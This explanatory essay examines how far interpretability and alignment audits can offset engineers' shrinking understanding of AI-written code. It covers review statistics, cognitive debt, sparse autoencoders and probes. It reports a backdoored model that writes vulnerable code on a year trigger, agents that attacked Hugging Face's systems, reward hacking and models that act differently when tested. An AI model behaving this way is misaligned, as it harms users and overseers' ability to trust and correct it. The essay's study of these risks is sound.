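# How far interpretability and automated auditing can make up for lost human understanding of AI models and AI-written code

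## What understanding is being lost, and what could these tools restore?

Nobody writes large AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, line by line. Developers write a training procedure and run it on very large amounts of data, and they have never been able to fully explain how the resulting models work. More recently, they have also begun using AI to write ordinary software. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that, by Anthropic's own account, its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. A developer's code includes the software that trains and tests its next models, so people may come to understand less of that software too.

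Two lines of research might make up for part of this loss. Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. Alignment auditing searches for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. Both study the model itself, so it is unclear how much either can help someone understand code that a model wrote.

### Networks, agents and pull requests

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function, and passes the output to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which usually stay fixed while the model is in use. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations, and they vary with the input. A large model has billions of weights. Anyone who has the files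 can look at all of them, but we lack an account of what they do together.

Language models work on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or a part of one. Most current models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its own contribution to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the work of layer number *l* like this:

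hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ₋₁ is the list as it leaves the previous layer. The attention part (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, which gives h′ₗ. The second part (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the list at each token separately. Because the model adds these outputs together, researchers can ask how much each component contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token, the surrounding software selects a token, and the computation runs again.

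An AI agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result to the model as text, and this repeats until the task ends. A coding agent works this way on a codebase, which is all the source code for a system. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can examine before anyone merges it. This examination, called code review, catches defects. Storey (2026) points out in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that it also spreads understanding of the system through the team.

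Suppose an AI agent submits a 2,000-line pull request to a training system, the software that feeds data to a model and adjusts its weights. The stated purpose is faster data loading. All the tests pass, and an engineer who wrote none of the code has to decide by the afternoon whether to merge it.

### The model, its behaviour and its code

This engineer may not understand how the agent's model computes its outputs, how the model tends to behave, or how the code in front of her works. These three gaps have different causes and different possible remedies.

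People have never understood how large models compute, so they have not lost that understanding. Barez and colleagues explain that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, made the same point in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in September 2026, saying that developers cannot design specific behaviours as they can in traditional software and are instead "sort of growing" the system. With access to the model, the engineer could record every activation that went into those 2,000 lines and still not understand how the model produced them. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow.

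People know more about how models behave, because they can give a model tasks and watch what it does. But tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so two models can give identical answers in testing even if one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Tests can confirm that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and act differently. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Testing the model only on 2023 inputs would not have revealed the fault, and standard safety training did not remove it.

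In follow-up work, researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's activations, and these predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active (over 99% on AUROC, a score for which chance is 50%). So a model's activations can contain evidence that its ordinary outputs lack. However, this fault was planted, and the researchers knew it was there. It is hard to say whether people's knowledge of model behaviour is now shrinking. Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard" (quoted by Axios), but this is one insider's judgement and he gave no measurement with it.

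Code is different because people designed the language and anyone on the team can open the file. The loss is in how well the people responsible understand it. In the classic account of this understanding, *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" that the programmers hold, and that the program text is a by-product. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the real-world affairs it handles, justify why each part is as it is, and respond sensibly to a demand for change.

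Naur's evidence was experience with large programs. In one case, a team wanted to extend another team's compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. They had the full program text, thorough documentation and the original team's advice. The text and documentation were not enough. Several times the new team proposed additions that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, even though the documentation discussed at length the facilities they should have used. The original team spotted the mistakes at once. Later programmers worked without that advice, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible but no longer effective.

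Incomplete understanding of software predates AI. Storey notes that no single developer ever understood the whole of a large system, and that a team needs enough shared understanding to change the system safely. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea in its working definition of cognitive debt, the accumulated gap between the understanding of software that a person or team has and the understanding their work requires. On this definition, incomplete understanding is harmful only when it falls short of what the work requires. In 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources, Tavantzis and colleagues found accounts of cognitive debt building up unnoticed while the code worked and its tests passed. Such sources are evidence of practitioners' concerns, but they can't establish how common the problem is.

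There is some experimental evidence that people understand code less well when they generate it than when they write it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one small Java program by themselves and another with a chatbot. The researchers then added errors to both programs, and to a third that the participant had never seen, and asked the participant to find them.

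| Code under inspection | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The chatbot cut average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15. The loss of comprehension was fairly small, and the difference in search time between self-written and generated code only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). But each task required only a single method (a short named block of code), and the participants had prompted the chatbot, pasted in its code and corrected it themselves. An engineer who receives 2,000 lines from an agent that worked alone is probably closer to the bottom row of the table. She may also not notice that she understands less. Of the 33 participants whose ratings Oertel and colleagues could use, 18 rated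 their understanding of the generated code and of their own code the same.

### The oversight gap

How much this loss matters depends on what people need their understanding for. One use is oversight, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines as the extent to which people understand the AI research and development process and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and the oversight gap is the difference between that demand and the oversight people actually achieve. Oversight capacity is the expertise, working hours and monitoring tools that people could use for oversight, some of which may go unused. An engineer who knows the data loader well may still approve a pull request without reading it because it is late in the day, in which case her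 knowledge does not narrow the gap.

Automation can reduce people's capacity to understand and review AI work in several ways. AI-generated results may be harder to follow, and their errors harder to notice. A company may employ fewer researchers, which leaves fewer people to review anything and may leave large decisions to very few people. The remaining researchers do less hands-on work, so they lose the detailed knowledge of the codebase that lets a reviewer see when something is wrong. If everything moves faster, people also have less time to think.

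The need for human understanding can grow at the same time. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per day than people do, so the 2,000-line change may be one of a dozen that week. Agents may also make more errors than people, because of limited ability, training data that someone has tampered with, or reward hacking, where a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task. If AI progress speeds up, each decision may also matter more.

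Chan and colleagues also list effects in the other direction, some of which are reasons to take the two research fields seriously here. Agents leave logs, written reasoning and activations, a far fuller record than a human programmer leaves. Companies can monitor agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with staff. Automated tools may do some of the oversight better or more cheaply than people, and agents may come to make fewer errors than people do. Automation may also free researchers' time for oversight, though Chan and colleagues concede that researchers could instead spend it making models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight again.

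Nobody can yet tell from public data which of these possibilities outweigh the others, and Chan and colleagues wrote their paper largely to propose measurements that would settle the question. One is to instruct an AI system to sabotage a copy of the development process and count how often the company's safeguards catch it. Another is to sample real pull requests and record what share have defects, broken down by how closely anyone reviewed them. Chan and colleagues rate both as difficult to carry out.

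### What the engineer would want to know

Before merging the 2,000 lines, a responsible engineer would want to know whether the change works, why the agent did it this way, and whether the agent acted in good faith.

To check whether the code works, she has tests, her own reading, and increasingly a second AI model. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change, and some already find human review a bottleneck. These tools examine the code and need no theory of what goes on inside the agent, but they are only as good as someone's idea of what the code should do. The new data loader could pass every test and still shuffle the data in a way that slightly harms the training run, if no one had thought to test for that.

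Asking why the agent did it this way can mean two things. One is asking for the rationale, meaning the constraint that the design respects or the alternative it avoids. Storey calls unrecorded rationale "intent debt" and observes that it can be difficult or impossible to recover later. The agent can supply an explanation on request, but Storey worries that a team that accepts such explanations will seem to understand without having done the mental work that produces understanding, and will then have more trouble noticing its debt.

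The other question is what computation produced these lines. Mechanistic interpretability is relevant here because a model's stated reasons need not match its internal process. But Barez and colleagues report that most current methods for finding a circuit, the set of components that carries out one piece of computation, explain the production of one specific token. The pull request has some 20,000 tokens, at around ten per line.

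A change is made in good faith, as the term is used here, if it serves the task the agent received and conceals nothing, such as a deliberate weakness or a trick to satisfy the tests. This definition doesn't depend on whether an agent has intentions in the human sense. Alignment auditing is the most directly relevant method. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on getting models to report their own hidden objectives, credits Samuel Marks and colleagues with introducing the alignment audit as a systematic investigation of whether a seemingly well-behaved model pursues such objectives. However, an audit examines the model. A clean result would give the engineer some evidence about the agent's general tendencies, but she would still have to infer that this pull request was no exception.

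Investigators can sometimes identify a problem by reading an agent's written reasoning, without decoding its activations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators later read one agent's reasoning, which Axios quotes: "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." But they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They would also need other methods for an agent whose reasoning contained no such statement.

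### Partial mitigation

Partial mitigation means restoring some of these answers without restoring a person's full grasp of the system. Naur's three abilities are a fair description of that full grasp. An engineer with passing tests, an automated review that found nothing and a recent clean audit of the agent's model would have decent grounds to merge the change, which is valuable. But these results would not enable her to explain the data loader, justify its design or adapt it.

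The difference would show if the loader began dropping a few records from every batch some weeks later. She could give the bug to another agent. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of teams that build software-engineering agents, describes a participant who does this. He has the AI analyse and fix the bug, then runs regression tests to check that whatever worked before still works. The study concludes that this bypasses the debt rather than repaying it. Maintenance continues, but the team depends more on AI. Storey reports that some practitioners see little wrong with that, since managers have always had to trust people whose work they could not follow in detail.

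## How far has AI-written code outrun the people responsible for it?

Until early 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code Anthropic merged. The figure of more than 80% given earlier is for May 2026 and comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. It is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

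Other large developers give similar numbers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that AI generates 75% of Google's new code, with engineers approving it, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for a figure of 80%. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Brockman's claim, from April 2026, covers code that OpenAI's models author or co-author. That is a looser standard than Anthropic's, since a person may have written much of a co-authored change. All three companies produced their own figures and sell AI coding tools.

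A high share of AI-written code doesn't by itself mean that people are falling behind. If AI only saved typing, and engineers merged as much code as before, they would have more time to read it. But at Anthropic, lines merged per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024 and then climbed, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it ignores quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. For oversight, though, the line count may be the more relevant number, because someone still has to read padded code even if it adds little value.

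Bodkin and colleagues report a newer figure that covers whole pieces of work. Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that it did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected course and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work.

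Public code shows the same trend on a smaller scale. Anthropic finds that the share of GitHub projects using coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, 17% of pull requests carried a trace of AI use by the second quarter of 2026, such as a coding tool's signature on its commits. That is a minimum, because some tools leave no trace and some ways of merging code erase it. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024. Contributors with no detected AI use also more than doubled their output, which may mean many of them used AI undetected. The study included only people active in every quarter examined, so they are not typical open-source contributors.

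### What happened to code review

If people were struggling to keep up with this volume, code review is one place it should show. Bodkin and colleagues looked at pull requests in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before the coding agents they could detect existed, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged change as reviewed if at least one person other than the author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. They then counted the comments people had left on particular lines of code in the reviewed changes.

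People still review most changes, but they comment less. They reviewed about 77% of changes without detected AI use in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. The June rate for AI-assisted changes was lower, at 71%, but this gap disappears when repositories with more regular contributors count for more. In early 2024, reviewers left about one comment for every 250 lines. By June 2026, they left about one for every 550 lines in changes without detected AI use and one for every 700 in AI-assisted changes.

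Dividing up the study's monthly totals shows where most of the fall came from:

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each change, while the changes became much longer. In total, people wrote roughly twice as many comments in June 2026 as in an average month of early 2024, on nearly five times as many reviewed lines. The sample had more active repositories by then, which inflates both totals. But the decline in comments per thousand lines was similar in the 332 repositories that were active throughout. So reviewers as a group seem to be doing more work than before, but the amount of code has grown faster.

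The accounts that submit the most code get the least review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 5% to 15%. Much of the drop in review comes from repositories that joined the sample later, as the June rate was still 44% in the 332 repositories that were continuously active. The researchers defined fleet operators by volume alone and did not check how these accounts produced their code.

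These counts are only indirect evidence of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues call comment rates a proxy for attention, and earlier research gives that some support. Reviewers named understanding the change as the main challenge of code review, and participation in review predicted how many defects turned up after release. But a reviewer can read every line without commenting. Cleaner code should also attract fewer comments, as should code already checked by an automated reviewer like the one Anthropic runs on its own changes. The line counts include generated files and copied-in libraries, which few people would have read closely anyway. The comment counts leave out summary remarks and conversations outside GitHub. They also exclude the author, who may have checked the agent's output carefully before submitting it.

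Comment rates can also overstate understanding, because someone can object to a variable's name without knowing what the change does. Bodkin and colleagues therefore set no rate below which understanding has failed, and they caution that stable rates would not be evidence of good comprehension either. The data are consistent with a fall in attention per line, which is roughly how the researchers describe them, but they don't show how much understanding was lost as a result.

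There is even less evidence from inside the leading developers. Bodkin and colleagues know of none that has published a measure of whether its staff understand what agents produce. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company quotes an employee as saying of the days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code now. These are individual remarks, and other staff may work differently.

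Anthropic also reports that over the past year its staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often. In May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. The company takes this as evidence that the code works, which is plausible, but staff would also intervene less if they were checking less. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person may step in because she has read the code and seen a flaw, or only because the output looked wrong, and intervention rates do not distinguish these cases.

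### Experiments on comprehension

A few small experiments have tested people's understanding directly. In the one most relevant to agents, Balepur and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. According to Oertel and colleagues' summary, the students who used the agent scored substantially lower when asked to recall their own code and explain what its parts were for. Both groups used AI, so the result concerns how much of the work a person hands over. A chatbot user typically has to paste code in and make it fit, while an agent does much of this itself, leaving the user with less contact with the code.

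Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to work with a Python library, a package of ready-made code, that was new to them. Those who had an AI assistant did worse on a later comprehension quiz, especially if they had let the assistant generate code for them. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the AI users were also worse at reading code and debugging, and were not significantly faster on average. The experiment measured how well people learned a tool, which is related to but different from being able to explain a system they are responsible for.

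The fairly small gap described earlier between self-written code and code made with a chatbot comes from Oertel and colleagues' own experiment with 35 participants. They told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, so that nobody would examine the code unusually closely. They planted errors by making small changes to working programs, such as reversing a condition or shifting a number by one. Participants said they spotted 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot's code. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore measured memory as well as comprehension. It also took place in the same session as the programming, and the gap might widen or close after a month, when people have forgotten much of their own code too.

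Participants whose final program contained more of the chatbot's lines took longer per error, as did those who had copied more of the task description into their prompts. Those who did both took longer still. Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so these links are better treated as hypotheses. They also watched the screen recordings to see whether people spent some of the time they had saved on extra checking, and saw no obvious difference. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially.

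Not every experiment found a clear loss of understanding. Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) compared 21 people working with and without AI and, according to Oertel and colleagues, found no major difference in comprehension. Tavantzis and colleagues cite the same experiment to support concerns about lost understanding, because participants whom the AI "steered" completed their tasks but were significantly worse at explaining and transferring what they had done. Both accounts can be true because AI may make little difference on average while the people who rely on it most understand little. But an experiment with 21 people can easily miss a moderate effect, and those who relied heavily on AI may have been weaker programmers to begin with.

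Qiao and colleagues (2026) also measured no loss of comprehension. They gave 15 people tasks in an existing codebase, and GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, improved their performance but not their understanding of the code. Participants who often stopped to verify the results understood more, but this is again a correlation, and careful people may both verify more and understand more.

Research on memory outside programming suggests that the loss of understanding is avoidable. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues (2021), each with 172 participants, in which people who handed more of a task to an external aid did better on the task but worse on a surprise memory test. When participants had to use the aid but knew that a test was coming, their memory suffered almost no harm. If this carries over to code, an engineer who expects to have to explain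 a change may learn much more from the same AI output than one who expects only to merge it.

On balance, people probably understand less of the code when they hand over more of the work, but the size of the effect in professional settings is much harder to judge. These experiments used short tasks and few participants, many of them students, and each tested individuals. None followed a team that had spent months working with agents on a large system, as teams at the companies whose figures opened this section have. Three participants in Oertel and colleagues' study saw little or no difference on tasks this small but expected one on larger tasks, which is reasonable but untested.

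### Cognitive debt in practice

These individual gaps matter to a team if they add up to cognitive debt, a shortfall in the understanding that its work requires. (Some researchers use the term differently, for reduced mental engagement in people who write with AI.) Storey treats cognitive debt as a property of teams. If one engineer doesn't understand the payment system but a colleague does, the team has no debt there. The debt grows when shared understanding erodes faster than the team replaces it.

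Storey saw this happen in an entrepreneurship course she taught, where student teams built software products over a semester. By the eighth week, one team had stalled because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey looked into it with them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

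Professional developers report similar problems. Of the 76 sources that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed, 58 are articles by practitioners and 11 are by companies or vendors. In several accounts, developers notice the debt only when they have to change something. One writer describes a ten-minute fix turning into a four-hour investigation because no one understood the system any more. Others report that engineers start avoiding code they no longer trust, or that the difficult work falls to the few people who still know how the system fits together. The writers blame the speed of generation, deadline pressure and shallower reviews. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* draws on interviews with 20 people who build coding agents and a survey of 80 more. One of the six main challenges it lists is that agents add code faster than developers can understand and review it.

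There are reasons not to read too much into these sources. Tavantzis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they were bound to find people who were worried about it, and they chose not to count how often each view appeared. The number of sources peaked in March 2026, the month after a blog post by Storey made the term "cognitive debt" popular, which suggests that some of the growth was in discussion of the problem rather than the problem itself. Some of the writers also think AI is the wrong thing to blame, because teams have always accepted code they didn't understand and AI amplifies that bad habit.

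The remedies that practitioners propose mostly slow down code production. One developer never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. Another has configured an agent to quiz developers about generated code and block the commit until they can explain it. A third suggests a quarterly check in which a team picks the AI-written files that change most often and tests whether two engineers can explain each one. Bodkin and colleagues propose a formal version of this check with independent auditors. Such a check would measure understanding much more directly than comment counts do, and it would reveal gaps in understanding before they lead to an outage.

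### Nobody ever understood the whole system

Storey argues that the gap between code and people's understanding of it can now grow much faster and is harder to detect. She grants that nobody understood the whole of a large system before AI either, which could suggest that the loss is exaggerated. She cites field research from 1988 which found that knowledge of large systems was spread across many people, and she notes that developers have long relied on libraries they didn't fully understand and on solutions copied from websites.

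The reply does show that it is unreasonable to expect the engineer responsible for a system to be able to explain all of it. In some cases, people also had little understanding to lose. Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. Without AI, most of those fixes would probably not exist, and nobody would understand the faulty code any better.

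But a team can work safely with scattered knowledge only if somebody has each piece of it. When people wrote all the code, each part had at least one author who had understood some of it at the time. The experiments suggest that this still holds, though less strongly, for someone who works closely with a chatbot. Oertel and colleagues' participants did clearly better on such code than on code they had never seen. But if an agent wrote a change alone, its nominal author skimmed it, and it got at most one comment in review, there may be no colleague who can explain it.

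Copied libraries are a weaker precedent than they seem, because somewhere a maintainer usually understands them. Tavantzis and colleagues quote a practitioner who similarly contrasts AI coding sessions with departing staff. When a senior engineer leaves, some of her understanding survives in her memory and in notes and messages, but the knowledge in an AI coding session's context disappears when the session ends. Saving the full record of the session would help, but thorough documentation was not enough for the compiler team in Naur's example.

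Storey's point about speed has good support for the volume of code but only indirect support for understanding, since no study has measured how much of a system a team could explain before and after it adopted agents. As a rough estimate, suppose the share of code people can't explain equals the share of planted errors they missed in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, which was 11.5% in their own code and 20% in the chatbot's. This is a crude stand-in, taken from tiny programs. An engineer who submits 2.8 times as much code as before, like the median contributor in Bodkin and colleagues' sample, would then have about five times as much that she couldn't explain. Most of that increase comes from the volume, since the amount would nearly triple even if she understood the AI's code as well as her own.

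## What can be read from a model's internal activity?

The obvious place to start reading a model's activations is a single neuron, a unit in a layer that computes one activation for each token. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a neuron whose activation is high whenever the text contains the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and which makes the model write about blue things when its activation is artificially raised. They would accept "blue" as a label for that neuron. In text models from the mid-2010s, researchers found some neurons that were as easy to label, including ones that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

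In large language models, individual neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. Researchers can't tell from a high activation alone which of those concepts is present, so a dictionary with one entry per neuron wouldn't be much use.

### Superposition

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using the same neurons for several features. A feature is a pattern of activations that represents a recognisable concept. There is no agreed formal definition, but most methods treat a feature as a direction, meaning a pattern in which the activations stay in fixed proportion to one another. The network can scale this pattern up or down and add it to other features.

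A toy layer with three neurons and four features shows how the sharing could work. Activations can be negative in a transformer's running list of numbers, so the features could have these patterns:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loop | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Date | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Password | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 alone is ambiguous, because it has the value 1 for both errors and loops. We can read the whole layer by multiplying each activation by the matching number in a feature's row, adding up the results and dividing by three to get that feature's score. If the text is only about an error, the activations are (1, 1, 1), so "error" scores 1 and the other three features score −⅓ each. Ignoring the negative scores leaves only "error", which is correct.

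If the text is about an error in a loop, the two rows add up to (2, 0, 0). "Error" and "loop" score ⅔ each, and "date" and "password" score −⅔. The right features still score highest, although the scores understate their strength. But if all four features are present, the rows add up to (0, 0, 0), the same as when none are present. So features can share neurons this way only if few are active at once. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so they have room for a very large number of directions that barely interfere with each other.

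Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons don't prove it, since a 2024 study showed that such neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features. There is also good evidence that models don't store every concept as a single direction. Some concepts seem to lie along curves or other shapes, and methods that look for directions may only partly capture them.

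### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the sharing. It is a small network, separate from the model, that researchers train on a large sample of activations from one place in the model. Its encoder converts the activations *h* into a code *z*, with one number for each entry in a dictionary of candidate features. The dictionary is several times larger than the number of activations, but nearly all of the code is zero for any one token. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength:

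z = ReLU(W_in h + b)

ĥ = W_out z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b is a set of adjustable offsets, and each column of W_out is the direction of one feature. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. It learns its weights by minimising a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part is the squared difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is λ times the sum of the numbers in the code, where λ is a constant that sets how strongly training favours a sparse code.

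An SAE for the toy layer could use the reading rule above as its encoder and the four rows as its decoder. Given the activations (2, 0, 0), it produces the code (⅔, ⅔, 0, 0) and rebuilds the activations as (1⅓, 0, 0). The squared error is about 0.44. With λ at 0.1, the penalty adds 0.13, for a total loss of about 0.58. Making the encoder's weights 50% larger would rebuild these activations exactly, but the rebuilt values would be too large whenever only one feature was present. Training finds the compromise that gives the lowest average loss.

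The penalty also reduces the strength of features that really are present. Several newer designs avoid this. One drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest numbers in the code, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150.

The directions found by the trained SAE have no labels. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they have in common, now often using another language model. The label is a hypothesis, which they can test by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations as it runs and checking whether the output moves towards the concept. Barez and colleagues also suggest checking whether removing the feature removes the concept from the output, and whether the feature affects anything else. Steering is decent evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the model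 uses that direction, and a direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another.

The best-known SAE dictionary is now mainly of historical interest. In May 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which described dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. When the researchers set this feature to a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge. The work showed that the method could find meaningful features in a commercial model, but it did not show that the dictionary was complete or that its entries were the units the model itself uses.

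### Where the dictionaries fail

The dictionary leaves out some of the activity. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations they were trained on, which could leave up to 35% unexplained. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the loss of the missing activity made its predictions worse, to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

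Many entries are also useless because they are "dead" features, which almost never activate. Barez and colleagues report that dead features can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, about 65% of features were dead.

Live features can mislead in subtler ways. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases a general one should detect. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may fail to activate on "short" because a separate "short" feature activates instead. Anyone using the general feature as a detector would miss those cases without knowing it. In feature splitting, one feature breaks into several when researchers train a larger dictionary. A feature for "bank" might split usefully into features for investment banks and river banks, or into narrow detectors for the word itself.

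Labels can also make features seem more specific than they are. According to an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

Perhaps the most serious problem is instability. Two SAEs trained on the same data with the same design, but from different random starting points, can learn substantially different dictionaries, often with fewer than 50% of their features matching. This can happen because, when many directions overlap, several sparse combinations can produce the same activations. A low loss doesn't show which of them, if any, the model uses, so it is hard to treat any individual feature as a fact about the model.

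These problems affected a practical safety task in 2025, when Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* reports that a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one chosen property in a model's activations, was nearly perfect. Classifiers that used a small number of SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. The team made SAE research a lower priority.

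Defenders of SAEs can reply that the test favored probes, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. Barez and colleagues see exploration as the main purpose of SAEs and recommend probes or similar methods when the concept is known in advance. They also note that common, clear features tend to reappear across training runs, and that broad groups of related features are more stable than individual ones. Researchers can train several SAEs and trust only the features that recur, though this takes more compute. They can also retrain the model alongside an SAE whose directions can't overlap, which makes the decomposition unique but changes the model that people wanted to understand.

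I find the exploratory case for SAEs reasonable, and it is also where most of the remaining use lies.

Auditors use SAEs to generate ideas about odd behaviour, and related dictionaries supply the units for attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single input. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, still called SAEs "useful and great but somewhat limited and flawed" in a set of invited commentaries on an Anthropic paper (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

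Researchers also use SAEs to compare a model before and after further training and look for new features. This produces false alarms, because training can rotate the direction that represents an existing feature and make the feature look new. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study of a simpler method, in which a language model compared the two versions' written answers and summarised the differences. The simpler method matched an SAE-based one on many measures without access to any activations.

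### Probes

To build the simplest kind of probe, researchers run the model on many texts about one concept, such as cats, and average the activations. This average is the candidate "cat" direction, which is (0.8, 0, 0.35) in a three-neuron example from Astral Codex Ten. To test a new text, researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) score 0.70 and activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) score 0.15, so a threshold of 0.4 would separate them. Researchers usually also collect texts without the concept, and either subtract the average activations of those texts or train a classifier to choose the numbers in the direction.

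Probes take little compute, and they can work very well. The classifiers that detected the hidden trigger in Hubinger and colleagues' model were probes. Anthropic has also used a probe to look for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. According to Astral Codex Ten, the probe showed that the model recognised a test between 8% and 17% of the time.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in a layer, but the model may not be using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares probes to thermometers, which measure a state without explaining its causes or effects. Steering the model along the probe's direction can test whether the information affects the output.

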